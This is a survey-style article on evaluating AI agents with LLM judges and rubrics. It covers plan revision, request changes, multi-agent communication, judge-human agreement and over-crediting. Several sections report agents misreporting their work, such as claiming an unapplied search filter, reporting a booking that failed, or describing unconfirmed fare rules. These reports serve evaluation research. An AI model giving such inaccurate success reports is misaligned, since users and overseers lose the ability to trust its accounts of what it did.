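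Fifteen criteria cover three dimensions:

| Dimension | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Structure | The plan matches the explanation, has correct dependencies, uses valid calls, records the right status for each step, and software can read it |
| Diagnosis | The explanation cites the old plan and the tool results accurately, finds the root cause, identifies the later steps affected, and doesn't speculate |
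| Revision | The agent changes only what is necessary, repairs all related steps, keeps the original goal, adds no pointless steps, and finishes in few rounds |

A judge grades thirteen of these as 0, 0.5 or 1. For the root cause, an explanation earns 1 if it identifies why the call failed, 0.5 if it finds the right area but describes only the symptoms, and 0 if it blames the wrong thing. A script checks whether the plan is readable, and a formula grades the number of rounds:

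$$E_5 = S \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{G}{T}\right)$$

$S$ is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, $G$ is the optimal number of rounds and $T$ is the number the agent needed. The calculation is 1 minus ToolMaze's recovery cost, with rounds in place of calls.

In one case, a user wanted a vegetable garden layout. A tool returned nothing because one argument had the wrong type. The agent blamed an earlier step and restarted the whole workflow, which caused further errors. It finished in 18 rounds instead of 6, so $E_5$ is 0.33. It still got full marks on the completion measure because the limit was 40 rounds.

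This happened often enough that completion hardly distinguished the models. Here are the Level 1 scores of seven of the 17 set-ups, out of 100.

| Model | Structure | Diagnosis | Revision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.56 | 78.94 | 55.18 | 94.78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.30 | 72.35 | 58.21 | 94.13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.90 | 61.72 | 48.23 | 93.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.51 | 81.81 | 41.21 | 92.61% |
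| GPT-4o | 56.08 | 59.10 | 39.16 | 92.21% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.61 | 57.08 | 25.72 | 91.84% |
| GPT-5 nano | 43.88 | 55.31 | 25.07 | 89.50% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest diagnosis score but scored much lower than Claude Opus 4.6 on revision, so a developer working on GPT-5.2 should gain more from improving how it updates plans than how it explains errors.

The absolute scores are harder to interpret because the judge is instructed in its prompt to be highly strict and not to give moderate or high scores by default. But the round count, which doesn't depend on the judge, confirms that the agents were inefficient. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 60.61 on $E_5$. This is equivalent to about 0.64 among the tasks it completed, the score an agent would get for taking 14 rounds on a task that needed 9.

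Guan and colleagues broke down diagnosis results by error type for two models. For both, redundant calls were the hardest errors to diagnose, and wrong argument names were among the easiest. This fits ToolMaze's results, since a redundant call usually causes no error message and a wrong argument name often does.

Other work supports grading whether a revision leaves sound parts of the plan alone. In *PDEU-Bench* (2026), 15 models produced a first plan that met both the user's preferences and the quality requirements in 31.86% of cases. After feedback from tools, only 7.02% of updated plans met both, because the models seldom replaced the invalid steps without breaking valid constraints. *SAGE* (2026) tested a planner that rewrites only the part of the plan that failed. It recovered as often as planners that rewrote the whole plan, which made 2.4 to 3.3 times as many model calls. A small change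 can still be wrong, so a grader also needs to check that the revised plan works.

Guan and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators on 400 samples per criterion. The grades matched exactly in 80.7% of cases, and the average difference was 0.12 points. Given these figures and a three-level scale, about one grade in twenty must have been at the opposite end of the scale from the human one. Agreement may be lower on new material, because the team repeatedly refined the judge's prompt against human labels. A second judge, GPT-4o, gave similar totals.

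Guan and colleagues then tested whether the grades could help train a better agent. They first trained Qwen3 8B on 4,924 examples that had scored more than 10 out of 15. They then used preference training on 3,187 pairs of attempts at the same task, in which the preferred attempt had scored over 5 points more than the other. The average rubric score rose from 43.86 to 49.10 on Level 1. Because a model trained on a judge's preferences might only have learned to produce what that judge scores highly, they also report measures that don't involve the judge.

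| Level 1 measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-use efficiency | 20.43 | 26.20 |
| Round efficiency ($E_5$) | 36.50 | 40.85 |
| Invalid plans | 10.25% | 5.90% |
| Tasks completed | 91.84% | 94.30% |

All four also improved on Level 2, so the model learned something useful. But round efficiency and plan readability are two of the fifteen criteria, and the training data favoured attempts that did well on them. The gains in tool-use efficiency and completion are more independent evidence. To find out how much the judge contributed, the researchers would have to train another model on pairs chosen only by the script and the formula.

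### Whether a new plan was necessary

Changing plans too often can be as harmful as never changing them. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) varied how often Llama 3.3 70B wrote a new plan in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The model scored 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step. Planning at every step also used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps. In a second test, agents navigated a partly visible network. The agent that planned at every step retraced its path the most and succeeded less often than agents that planned at moderate intervals. A rubric that gives credit for every revision would reward excessive replanning.

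Paglieri and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to judge whether each new plan was justified. A new plan counted as justified if the agent had completed the previous one or if unexpected circumstances, such as a new threat or low health, clearly motivated the change. This criterion is narrow, and the judge can apply it using the observations before the new plan, without information about whether that plan succeeded.

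Paglieri and colleagues used the judge to compare an 8-billion-parameter agent before and after reinforcement learning, over 100 games each. The share of justified replans rose from 35% to 41%, and the share of plans completed within 15 steps rose from 16% to 20%. The two shares may overlap because, under the judge's prompt, a new plan that follows a completed one also counts as justified, although they describe justified replans as plans that the agent abandoned because circumstances had changed. They don't report a comparison of the judge's verdicts with human ones.

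A judge that looks only at new plans misses revisions the agent should have made but didn't, so an agent that ignored every error would never receive a "no". ToolMaze starts from known faults and doesn't separately count the times an agent changed a working plan. To catch both mistakes, an evaluator needs two lists from each log, one of the events that called for a revision and one of the revisions the agent made.

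### When the user changes the request

When a user changes the request while the agent is working, the agent has to decide which of its earlier work is still valid. *DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 181 web tasks and three kinds of change. In a flight search, the user might add a requirement (only nonstop flights), replace one (an overnight flight instead of a daytime one) or make a replacement conditional (an overnight flight is acceptable if daytime flights cost over $150 more). In the conditional case, both the agent and the evaluator must read the prices to know which requirement applies.

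An agent that learns of a change before it searches has an easier job than one that has already chosen a flight. DynaRev therefore delivers each change when the agent reaches a particular stage, such as seeing the first search results. Delivering changes at a fixed point in the run would not have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues measured how far through the original task each agent was at the first change, and the most and least advanced agents on the same task differed by a median of 36 percentage points.

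A language model decides when the agent has reached the stage. Two people checked 30 of these decisions; one judged 90% of them to be on time, and the other judged 77% to be.

After each change, a judge reads at most the next three actions and decides whether they fit the new request. At the end, a separate check uses the agent's answer and the pages it visited to decide whether it met each requirement. The table's two middle columns show the average share of a change's requirements that the agent met, split by whether the judge found that those first actions fit the new request.

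| Agent | Prompt responses | Met after a prompt response | Met without one | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66.8% | 68.3% | 64.4% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.4% | 72.0% | 69.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 68.4% | 60.9% | 57.7% | 39.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.3% | 67.7% | 62.8% | 36.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.8% | 58.7% | 46.5% | 28.2% |

Responding promptly to a changed request was a weak sign that an agent would meet the new requirements, except perhaps for GPT-6.1 Sol. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adapting immediately and satisfying the request in the end are different abilities. For instance, one agent correctly worked out that a condition had made a cheaper option eligible, but then chose a more expensive one.

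The measure may also be part of the reason. An agent can sensibly finish what it is doing before it turns to the new request, and three actions may be too few to see the change. The judge may also misread some of the actions, and the human check covered only the timing of the changes. The final scores count a requirement as unmet even if the agent never received it, so an agent that gets stuck early loses points for changes it had no chance to handle.

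A low score on a task with changed requests does not necessarily mean that the changes caused it. For 30 tasks in which the user only added requirements, Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that stated all the requirements at the start. Across the five agents, adding requirements gradually led to higher scores in 32% of cases, lower scores in 28% and the same scores in 40%.

When a request changed during a task, combining all the instructions so far into one updated request and leaving the browser as it was raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's average score from 0.647 to 0.718 and reduced the number of steps. Resetting the browser lowered the score to 0.586, and doing both lowered it to 0.525. These results cover only one model, but they agree with the evidence on tool errors that a good revision keeps the work that is still valid.

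An agent can also make the mistake of keeping too much of its old plan when a request changes. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes a task in which the user asks for a comparison of walking and driving times to a university, then gives a new starting point partway through. An unsuccessful agent may acknowledge the message but leave the old starting point in the form, and so compare times for the old route. A judge should therefore check whether the agent's later actions reflect the new requirement, and not accept an acknowledgement as proof of a revision.

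### The revision in the train run

The two timeouts are a clear trigger for step 5. The agent had little to diagnose because it couldn't find out why the operator's system didn't answer. Its new plan replaced only the failed step and kept the user's goal, so it would earn full marks for both on ParaRecover's scale. A yes-or-no judge should also accept the change as justified.

The agent loses marks on the criterion for repairing all related steps. Under its original plan, it could have reported that it had confirmed the fare rules. Once it replaced that step, it needed to change the report too, but its closing message still described the old plan. A score of 0.5 seems right, because the agent repaired the booking but not the message. A grader can't tell from the log whether the agent forgot about the substitution or chose to hide it.

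## Grading communication between agents

Suppose the agent in the train run had handed the fare-rules check to a second agent. The second agent's calls timed out twice, and it reported that the fare was refundable. Its message was clear, relevant, short and within its role, but it didn't mention that the operator's system never answered, which the first agent needed to know before booking.

When several agents share a task, a judge can grade their messages for clarity, relevance, fit with each agent's role and whether they pass on the facts other agents need. Evaluators also measure how much the agents communicate, usually in messages or tokens. It is hardest to grade whether a message passes on the needed facts, because the judge has to know what the other agent lacked. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which connector a customer ordered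 and another knows which connector arrived. On its own, each agent can only estimate a 50% chance that the two match. Exchanging these estimates would be honest and clear but wouldn't help, because the agents have to tell each other the connector types.

Graders of customer-support agents assess messages to a customer, but the log doesn't show what the customer knows. When two agents communicate, a complete log shows the information each one had, although logs often record a sub-agent's instructions more fully than its work.

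### MultiAgentBench

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used communication grades. In it, teams of agents write research proposals, build structures in Minecraft, diagnose database faults and write code. They also bargain over products and play Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them.

The judge grades communication using a prompt that contains the task, the agents' profiles and relationships, all their messages and the results of the task. The judge considers whether the agents used the results to make decisions, wrote clearly, acted in line with their profiles and relationships, and helped the task progress. A second prompt, for grading planning, contains the profiles and the planning records. Both prompts use a five-point scale.

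| Grade | Communication | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear, precise messages that fully fit the profiles and relationships | Clear assignments, well-defined roles and the best distribution of work in every round |
| 4 | Mostly effective, with minor lapses | Mostly effective, with slight inefficiencies |
| 3 | Acceptable, with moderate ambiguity | Acceptable, but some roles or assignments are unclear or suit the agents badly |
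| 2 | Often unclear, causing significant miscommunication | Often ambiguous, with noticeable inefficiency |
| 1 | Largely ineffective and confusing | Unclear assignments, undefined roles and unreasonable workloads |

The anchors differ mainly in vague words such as "minor" and "moderate". The communication prompt also doesn't mention repetition. In a log that Zhu, Du and colleagues present as bad communication, two Minecraft agents send each other the same offer of help five times in a row. Each message is clear and fits the agents' relationship, so a judge following the listed criteria might grade the exchange too generously.

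The coordination score is the mean of the two grades, multiplied by 20 in the published results. A team that exchanges no messages gets 0 for communication.

A separate measure tracks milestones. A language model follows the run, decides when the team has reached a milestone and names the agents that contributed. With $N$ agents, $M$ milestones and $n_j$ milestones to which agent $j$ contributed, the score is

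$$\text{KPI} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j$$

Suppose four agents reach four milestones. The score is 4/16, or 0.25, whether each agent handles one milestone or one agent handles all four while the others do nothing. The measure can't distinguish an efficient division of labour from idleness. A team gets full marks only if every agent contributes to every milestone.

In research tasks, large teams can't get full marks because the model is instructed to name only the two or three main contributors to a shared milestone. A team of seven can score at most 3/7, or about 0.43. Zhu, Du and colleagues found that the score fell as research teams grew from one agent to seven. They attribute the drop to the complexity of working together, but the limit on contributors would also lower the score.

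*AgentWorld* (2026) tries to identify idle agents more directly. A language model starts from the action that completed the task and works backwards through the rounds to find the earlier actions that made it possible.

### High coordination scores and failed tasks

The table shows two of the six MultiAgentBench scenarios, with all scores out of 100.

| Model | Minecraft: coordination | Minecraft: task | Coding: coordination | Coding: task |
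|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.50 | 33.60 | 66.30 | 65.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.00 | 9.15 | 74.40 | 56.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.40 | 6.12 | 67.24 | 59.90 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.60 | 5.05 | 76.20 | 55.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.00 | 0.21 | 67.18 | 62.10 |

In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score, 75, but placed almost no blocks correctly. Fewer than half of its tool calls could run, compared with about 80% for the other Llama models and nearly all for the GPT models. A team can coordinate well and still fail because its calls don't work, but under the grading prompts, the communication and planning scores should reflect whether the messages and plans helped the task progress. That makes 75 hard to justify for a team that built almost nothing.

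In coding, the models' ranking by coordination is the exact reverse of their ranking by task score. Five models are too few to conclude that coordination does harm, but these results don't support using the coordination score to predict success. Zhu, Du and colleagues call it a good indicator on the grounds that the same model leads on both scores in three scenarios, but their figures show this in only two, bargaining and Werewolf.

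### The human check

To validate the judge, Zhu, Du and colleagues had six annotators familiar with language research grade 60 Werewolf tasks, two annotators per task. The annotators had the same instructions and material as the judge. The grades were averaged for each model.

| Model | Communication: human | Communication: judge | Planning: human | Planning: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.19 | 3.12 | 3.19 | 3.00 |
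| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.94 | 3.89 | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.61 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.75 | 4.00 | 3.44 | 3.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.62 | 3.00 | 3.06 | 3.00 |

According to the paper's text, human and judge scores for communication differ by at most 0.38, but the difference for GPT-4o-mini is 0.61. People ranked it third of the five models for communication, while the judge ranked it joint last.

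Three of the judge's five planning averages are exactly 3.00, which suggests that it gave nearly all of those runs a 3. Giving every run a 3 for planning would have missed the human averages by 0.29 points on average, and the judge missed them by 0.27, so the close match is almost no evidence that it can recognise good planning. The evidence is better for communication, where a constant 3 would have missed by 0.57 and the judge missed by 0.27.

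Averages can also hide errors on individual runs. The check covered only Werewolf, one of the two scenarios in which the same model led on both scores, so it provides no evidence about the coordination grades in Minecraft or coding.

### Grades that include the answer

In *ProtocolBench*, Du, Su and colleagues (2026) compared four protocols for exchanging messages between agents, keeping the models, prompts and tools the same. On GAIA questions, a judge gave each run a single grade from 1 to 5 for the problem-solving process and the final answer together. The judge's rubric covers factual accuracy, task completion and coherent reasoning.

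Teams using the A2A protocol had the highest quality grade (2.51, against 2.33 for the next best) and the highest success score (9.29, against 7.28). But a correct answer raises the quality grade, so the higher grade isn't separate evidence that these teams worked together better. They might have exchanged equally good messages and got more answers right.

MultiAgentBench has a milder form of this problem because its communication judge receives the task results. Hiding those results from the judge would prevent it, as with plan grades. ProtocolBench's measurements of delay and message size avoid the problem because they don't use a judge.

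### Counting facts and messages

Another way to grade communication is to count the facts that reached the other agent. Liang, Zhu and Yang (2024), in *AntEval*, had language models play a fantasy role-playing game in which one character holds knowledge that the players must discover through conversation. After 30 turns, the researchers asked each player what it had learned. GPT-4 condensed the character's knowledge into $k$ key points, did the same with the player's answer and counted the matches, $s$. The "information exchange precision" is

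$$p = \frac{s}{k}$$

A player that can report three of five points scores 0.6. On average, GPT-4 scored 60.4%, GPT-3.5 55.9% and Llama 2 70B, the best open model, 9.6%.

A pleasant conversation that reveals nothing scores zero, which is an advantage over a general grade for clarity. But the measure depends on a model's judgement. GPT-4 wrote the hidden knowledge, summarised both sides and matched the points, and it was also one of the models under test. A low score also doesn't show which side was at fault, since the player may have failed to ask or may have forgotten, or the character may have failed to answer.

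*Silo-Bench* (2026) tries to separate failures to share facts from failures to combine them. It compares the average quality of the agents' answers with the share of agents that got the answer fully right, and attributes the gap to poor combining. But poor sharing can also cause a gap, because an agent that never received one of ten facts could still give a nearly correct answer.

The tokens agents use to communicate are easy to count but harder to combine with task quality in a single score. *MASBench* (2026) counts the tokens in messages between agents and calculates the task score per 1,000 tokens. A team that scores 90 with 3,000 tokens gets 30, while a team that scores 40 with 500 tokens gets 80. Anyone who wants the task done would prefer the first team, so reporting the task score and token count separately is more informative than reporting their ratio.

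*CoCoBench* (2026) gives separate scores for dividing up tasks, doing them in the right order, keeping agents from using the same resource at once, and handing work over. Across 897 runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, the correlations between these scores were between −0.10 and 0.16, so averaging them would combine abilities that seem largely unrelated. However, the correlations may understate how related the abilities are, because each task tests one ability and may provide little evidence about the others.

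### Classifying communication failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified what went wrong in failed runs instead of grading messages. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 types of failure in three categories: faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. Misalignment, which includes restarting a conversation for no reason and ignoring what another agent said, accounted for 32.3% of the failures.

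The human annotators reached a very high kappa of 0.88, but they did so on 15 logs and after several rounds of discussion. Annotators who had only the written definitions would probably agree less. OpenAI's o1, used as a judge, reached a kappa of 0.58 with the experts, and 0.77 when its prompt included examples.

Some failures are harder to label than others. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently labelled 536 failures of multi-agent systems. They agreed least on whether the agents were repeating themselves or making no progress, with a kappa of only 0.374. The five identical offers of help in Minecraft are easy to label, but it is harder to judge two agents that restate a plan in new words, because they may be wasting time or making sure that they agree.

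MAST labels also depend on how much the agents communicate. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) points out that several types of misalignment can occur only if agents exchange messages, so a team that sends none will appear free of them. MultiAgentBench, by contrast, gives silence a 0, even if the agents did not need to communicate.

The same message can also be right or wrong depending on whom the agent works for. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes acts that are faithful to one person but fail another. For example, an agent that bargains for a buyer should keep the buyer's budget from the seller's agent, but withholding it from a colleague could ruin a purchase. A judge therefore has to account for each agent's role before penalising withheld information.

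### Whether communication grades predict results

*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) found that better messages don't necessarily lead to better results. In this benchmark, three "directors" each see a different side of a block structure and tell a builder, who can't see the target, what to do. A judge answers yes-or-no questions about each director's private reasoning and messages, and about all the directors' messages taken together. These are the averages for seven proprietary and eight open models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

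| | Proprietary models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Grade for private reasoning | 0.829 | 0.658 |
| Grade for messages | 0.642 | 0.502 |
| Progress on the structure | 0.387 | 0.525 |

The grades for individual reasoning and messages were nearly the same whether or not the builder then made a move the software had verified as correct. The grade for the messages taken together was much lower when the builder made no such move. However, that grade measures whether a sensible builder could have found a correct move. GPT-4o-mini was both the judge and the builder, so the judge may partly have been predicting its own behaviour. Nath and colleagues had no human grades to compare with the judge's.

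In the study, directors who made more use of their own view told the builder to remove more blocks, which slowed progress. The set-up may have contributed to this result. Each turn, the software offered the builder up to five moves toward the target, so vague instructions could still lead to a good move, while a precise but wrong instruction could prevent one.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines which errors separate failed debates from successful ones. Agents answered questions over several rounds and could change their answers after reading each other's. Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error.

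| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the problem | 8% | 60% |
| Failing to recover or correct an error | 37% | 94% |

A grade that only counts errors would therefore miss most of the difference between success and failure. But some of the labels in the table nearly repeat the outcome. A group that keeps a wrong view of the problem to the end seldom gives the right answer, and people are more likely to call an agreement premature if it turns out to be wrong. Pitre and colleagues hid the outcome when labelling the successful debates, but took the labels for the failed ones from summaries of what had gone wrong. Hindsight may have inflated the difference, though evidently not for reasoning errors.

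The best evidence that particular communication habits matter comes from an experiment by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*. They split puzzles between two agents so that neither could solve them alone, and a program scored the answers. A judge made four yes-or-no checks on each conversation:

- Could every claim be traced to something that either agent had stated?
- Did at least one agent ask the other for a specific fact?
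- Did a message combine the facts from both sides before the decisive claim?
- Did the agent receiving the answer work it out again before the conversation ended?

Successful pairs passed all four checks more often than failed pairs. On 100 conversations, the judge's agreement with the majority of four experts, measured by kappa, was between 0.67 and 0.73 for three of the checks and 0.51 for the fourth, working the answer out again.

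Sun and colleagues then added instructions for all four habits to the agents' prompts. This closed about 38% (95% CI 24% to 52%) of the gap between the pairs' scores and those of a single agent with the whole puzzle. Without the instruction to work the answer out again, the prompts closed only about 10% of the gap. That habit may therefore be one of the most important to grade, although it is the one on which the judge agreed least with experts.

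The judge's labels barely improved predictions of how much a pair would lose by working together. Without them, a statistical model that used the agents' identity, the type of puzzle and simple features such as message length and how often the agents expressed agreement ranked the losses on unseen puzzles fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.76. A team that only wants a warning of poor results could rely on these cheaper measures and use the judge only to find out which habit to change.

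## How far judges agree with human graders

Evaluators support claims that a judge is reliable by showing that its grades match its own earlier grades for the same runs, those of other judges, or those of human experts. Only agreement with human experts is direct evidence that the grades are right.

Suppose a judge is meant to grade whether the agent's closing message was truthful, but instead passes confident messages and fails any that admit a problem. Here are its verdicts, and those of a second judge with the same bias, on four invented versions of the train run.

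| Closing message | Judge A | Judge A again | Judge B | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to have confirmed the fare rules, after two timeouts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Claims to have reserved a window seat, with no such call | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Admits that it relied on the refund marks | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Warns that the email may not have arrived, after a mail error | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

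Judge A gives the same grades on every run, and they match judge B's, but they are all wrong. Averaging five more runs would not change the grades.

Real judges also share mistakes. In *From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini graded the same 100 pieces of work, in which models planned solutions to maths problems or found and fixed errors. The two judges agreed with each other 96% of the time, but with human annotators only 85% and 86%. If their mistakes were independent, two judges of that accuracy would agree on about 75% of pass-or-fail verdicts. The reported figures imply that both were wrong on about one item in eight, so checking one judge against the other would reveal few of their errors. DeepSeek-V3 erred mostly by accepting weak work, with a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.81.

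### Finding the error: TRAIL

Deciding whether a run failed is easier than finding where it went wrong. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators marked 841 errors in 148 agent logs. About four-fifths of the logs come from work on research questions and the rest from work on software bugs. On the strictest measure, a judge must name both the type of error, from a list of about 20, and the span of the log where it occurred.

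The best early model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the research logs and 5% on the coding logs. The often-quoted overall figure of 11% is close to the unweighted average of the two, although there are nearly four times as many research logs as coding logs. The coding logs averaged over 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models could not process them.

In May 2026, Madvil and colleagues at the evaluation company Deepchecks reported much higher scores for a system that judges most spans separately. The table compares its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, with those of judges that read the whole log in one call.

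| Judge | Research: type of error (F1) | Research: type and place | Coding: type of error (F1) | Coding: type and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one call | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4, one call | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4, span by span | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Given a whole coding log in one call, GPT-5.4 often identified the kinds of error it contained but almost never located them. The logs it was scored on were also easier than the full set, because the 6% of research logs and 23% of coding logs that exceeded its context window were excluded.

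The jump in the "type and place" columns is hard to interpret because two papers define that score differently for the same benchmark. Madvil and colleagues define it as the share of the judge's reported errors that match a human label, so a judge could get a perfect score by reporting one obvious error per log. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of human-labelled errors that the judge recovers, so a judge could get a perfect score by reporting every type of error in every span. Either strategy would lower F1, and the F1 columns show a real but much smaller gain from judging span by span.

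A judge also needs the text of the steps. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a GPT-4o judge that received only each step's name, status and attributes never identified the exact step with the error. Always guessing the middle step would have been right in 10% of the research logs and 3% of the coding logs.

### Rule-based checks and judges err in opposite directions

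*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared language-model judges and rule-based checks with human experts. Six experts reviewed 1,302 runs by web agents and recorded whether each agent had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated actions unnecessarily. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful. One check failed an agent that correctly named Acadia as the nearest national park, because the agent answered in a full sentence and the rule required only the name.

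The twelve model judges recognised more of the successes, between 71% and 90%, but none had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs each one passed had failed. These are the success rates of four agents on the WebArena tasks according to each grader.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Rule-based check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
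| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts rated GPT-4o 9 points higher than Qwen, but the judge and the rules both put Qwen ahead. Compared with the experts' scores, the judge's were 19 points higher for Qwen and 8 points higher for GPT-4o, while the rules' were 4 points lower for Qwen and 17 points lower for GPT-4o. The ranking would have stayed the same if each grader had shifted every agent's score by the same amount. Averaging the two automatic scores would still put Qwen ahead.

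The results for the two process questions were worse. A GPT-4o mini judge flagged many runs for side effects, but the experts found them in only about 7% of those runs. It was usually right when it reported repetition, but it caught only 59% of the repetitive runs when it had no view of the final web page, and 17% when it was shown both a screenshot and the page's structure. All of these judges are now old, so the numbers shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models, but they show that a judge can be passable on one question and nearly useless on another about the same run.

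### Are the judge's explanations right?

A developer who uses a judge to debug an agent needs the explanation to be right as well as the verdict. *Counsel*, released in June 2026, tests this with 1,131 human assessments of what judges wrote about individual steps. The agents handled customer requests in a shop or wrote data-analysis code. Three experienced data scientists labelled each critique as fully right, right about the place but wrong about the reason, or unjustified. Pooling the published counts gives these shares:

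| Judge | Critiques | Fully right | Right place, wrong reason | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3 235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

The dataset's headline figures for the strongest judge, about 88% for locating the faulty step and 65% for explaining the fault, are slightly higher than any judge's scores over all the runs. About a quarter of the critiques identified a faulty step but explained the fault incorrectly. A benchmark that checks only locations would give the judge full credit for those critiques.

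Qwen3 has slightly better percentages than GPT-OSS at high effort, but it produced fewer critiques. On the same runs, 148 of Qwen3's critiques were fully correct, compared with 250 of GPT-OSS's. The annotators assessed only the steps that a judge had flagged, so these figures don't measure how many errors both judges missed. A judge that flagged only one obvious error would therefore get an excellent percentage.

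The annotators could also read each run to the end, while the judges saw it only up to the step being graded. A judge might reasonably object that an agent had skipped a check, but an annotator who saw the agent make the check two steps later would call the objection unjustified. Some of the measured disagreement probably comes from the annotators' hindsight. Grades from annotators who stopped reading at the same step as the judges could have shown how much.

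### Why fluent failures pass

Over-crediting means grading a failed or flawed run as better than it was. A log contains both tool results and the agent's own commentary, which is easier to read. The commentary is also correct much of the time, so a judge that relies on it will usually be right. But agents often don't detect their own failures, and their commentary then sounds just as confident. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that tried several times to apply a search filter, never succeeded, and then wrote that it had. The judge repeated the claim in its explanation and graded the run as successful.

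Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tried to fix this by changing the rubric and leaving the judge alone. Their method, RubricForge, needs a set of runs with known outcomes and works as follows:

1. The judge grades a few training runs with a generic rubric.
2. A language model receives the rubric, the runs that the judge got wrong and their true outcomes. It rewrites the rubric to correct those verdicts, and it may refer only to evidence that is visible in a log.
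3. The judge tries the new rubric on a separate validation set, and the software keeps promising versions for further rewriting.
4. After about 200 judgements, the software freezes the version that agreed with the most validation outcomes.

Once frozen, the rubric can grade runs whose outcome is unknown. On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, agreement with the validation outcomes rose from 17 of 26 runs to 20. The final test used 62 runs on tasks that weren't used to rewrite the rubric, and 10 of those runs succeeded.

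| Judge | Failures passed (of 52) | Successes passed (of 10) | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic rubric | 9 | 2 | 72.6% | 0.03 |
| Rewritten rubric | 6 | 2 | 77.4% | 0.09 |
| Generic rubric plus four labelled examples | 17 | 3 | 61.3% | −0.02 |
| Fail every run | 0 | 0 | 83.9% | 0 |

The new rubric over-credited six runs and the old one nine. That is a third fewer, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as about half as often. The two rubrics gave different verdicts on only three runs, and the new one was right each time. If neither rubric were better, one of them would still be right on all three by chance one time in four. On WebShop, a set of shopping tasks, the new rubric passed 22 of the 47 failed runs and the old one passed 23.

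Quinn and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in overall agreement is not statistically significant. They argue that false passes matter more, since passing a broken agent means releasing it, while failing a good run only means a retry. That is true for some uses, but a judge with few false passes is useful only if it also recognises successes. The judge in the last row of the table had no false passes, but it missed eight out of ten successes with either rubric. It was a 7-billion-parameter model that also served as the agent. Its verdicts are perfectly repeatable because the software always picks the most likely answer, but its kappa is 0.09.

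The three corrected verdicts do show what kind of evidence a better rubric can direct a judge towards. All three came from the airline tasks:

- The agent described the savings from downgrading some seats but never made the change.
- The agent told the customer that a certificate was available at once, without having verified the order.
- The booking tool returned an error because the payment didn't add up, and the agent reported a successful booking.

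With the generic rubric, the judge scored each of these runs at least 0.85 out of 1. The new rubric requires the agent to fulfil the request with the user's explicit confirmation, and when that criterion was removed, the judge missed one more failure. In the payment case, the judge reached the right verdict but cited failed authentication as the main criterion, so a developer who trusted the explanation would have looked for a login problem.

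### When a rubric learns the outcome

A rubric fitted to outcomes may stop measuring process. An outcome check would label the train run a success. If that run were in the training set and the judge failed it for the false statement about the fare rules, the software would count the verdict as a mistake and look for a rubric that passes such runs. With enough examples like this, the method would remove the criterion the judge used to fail the run.

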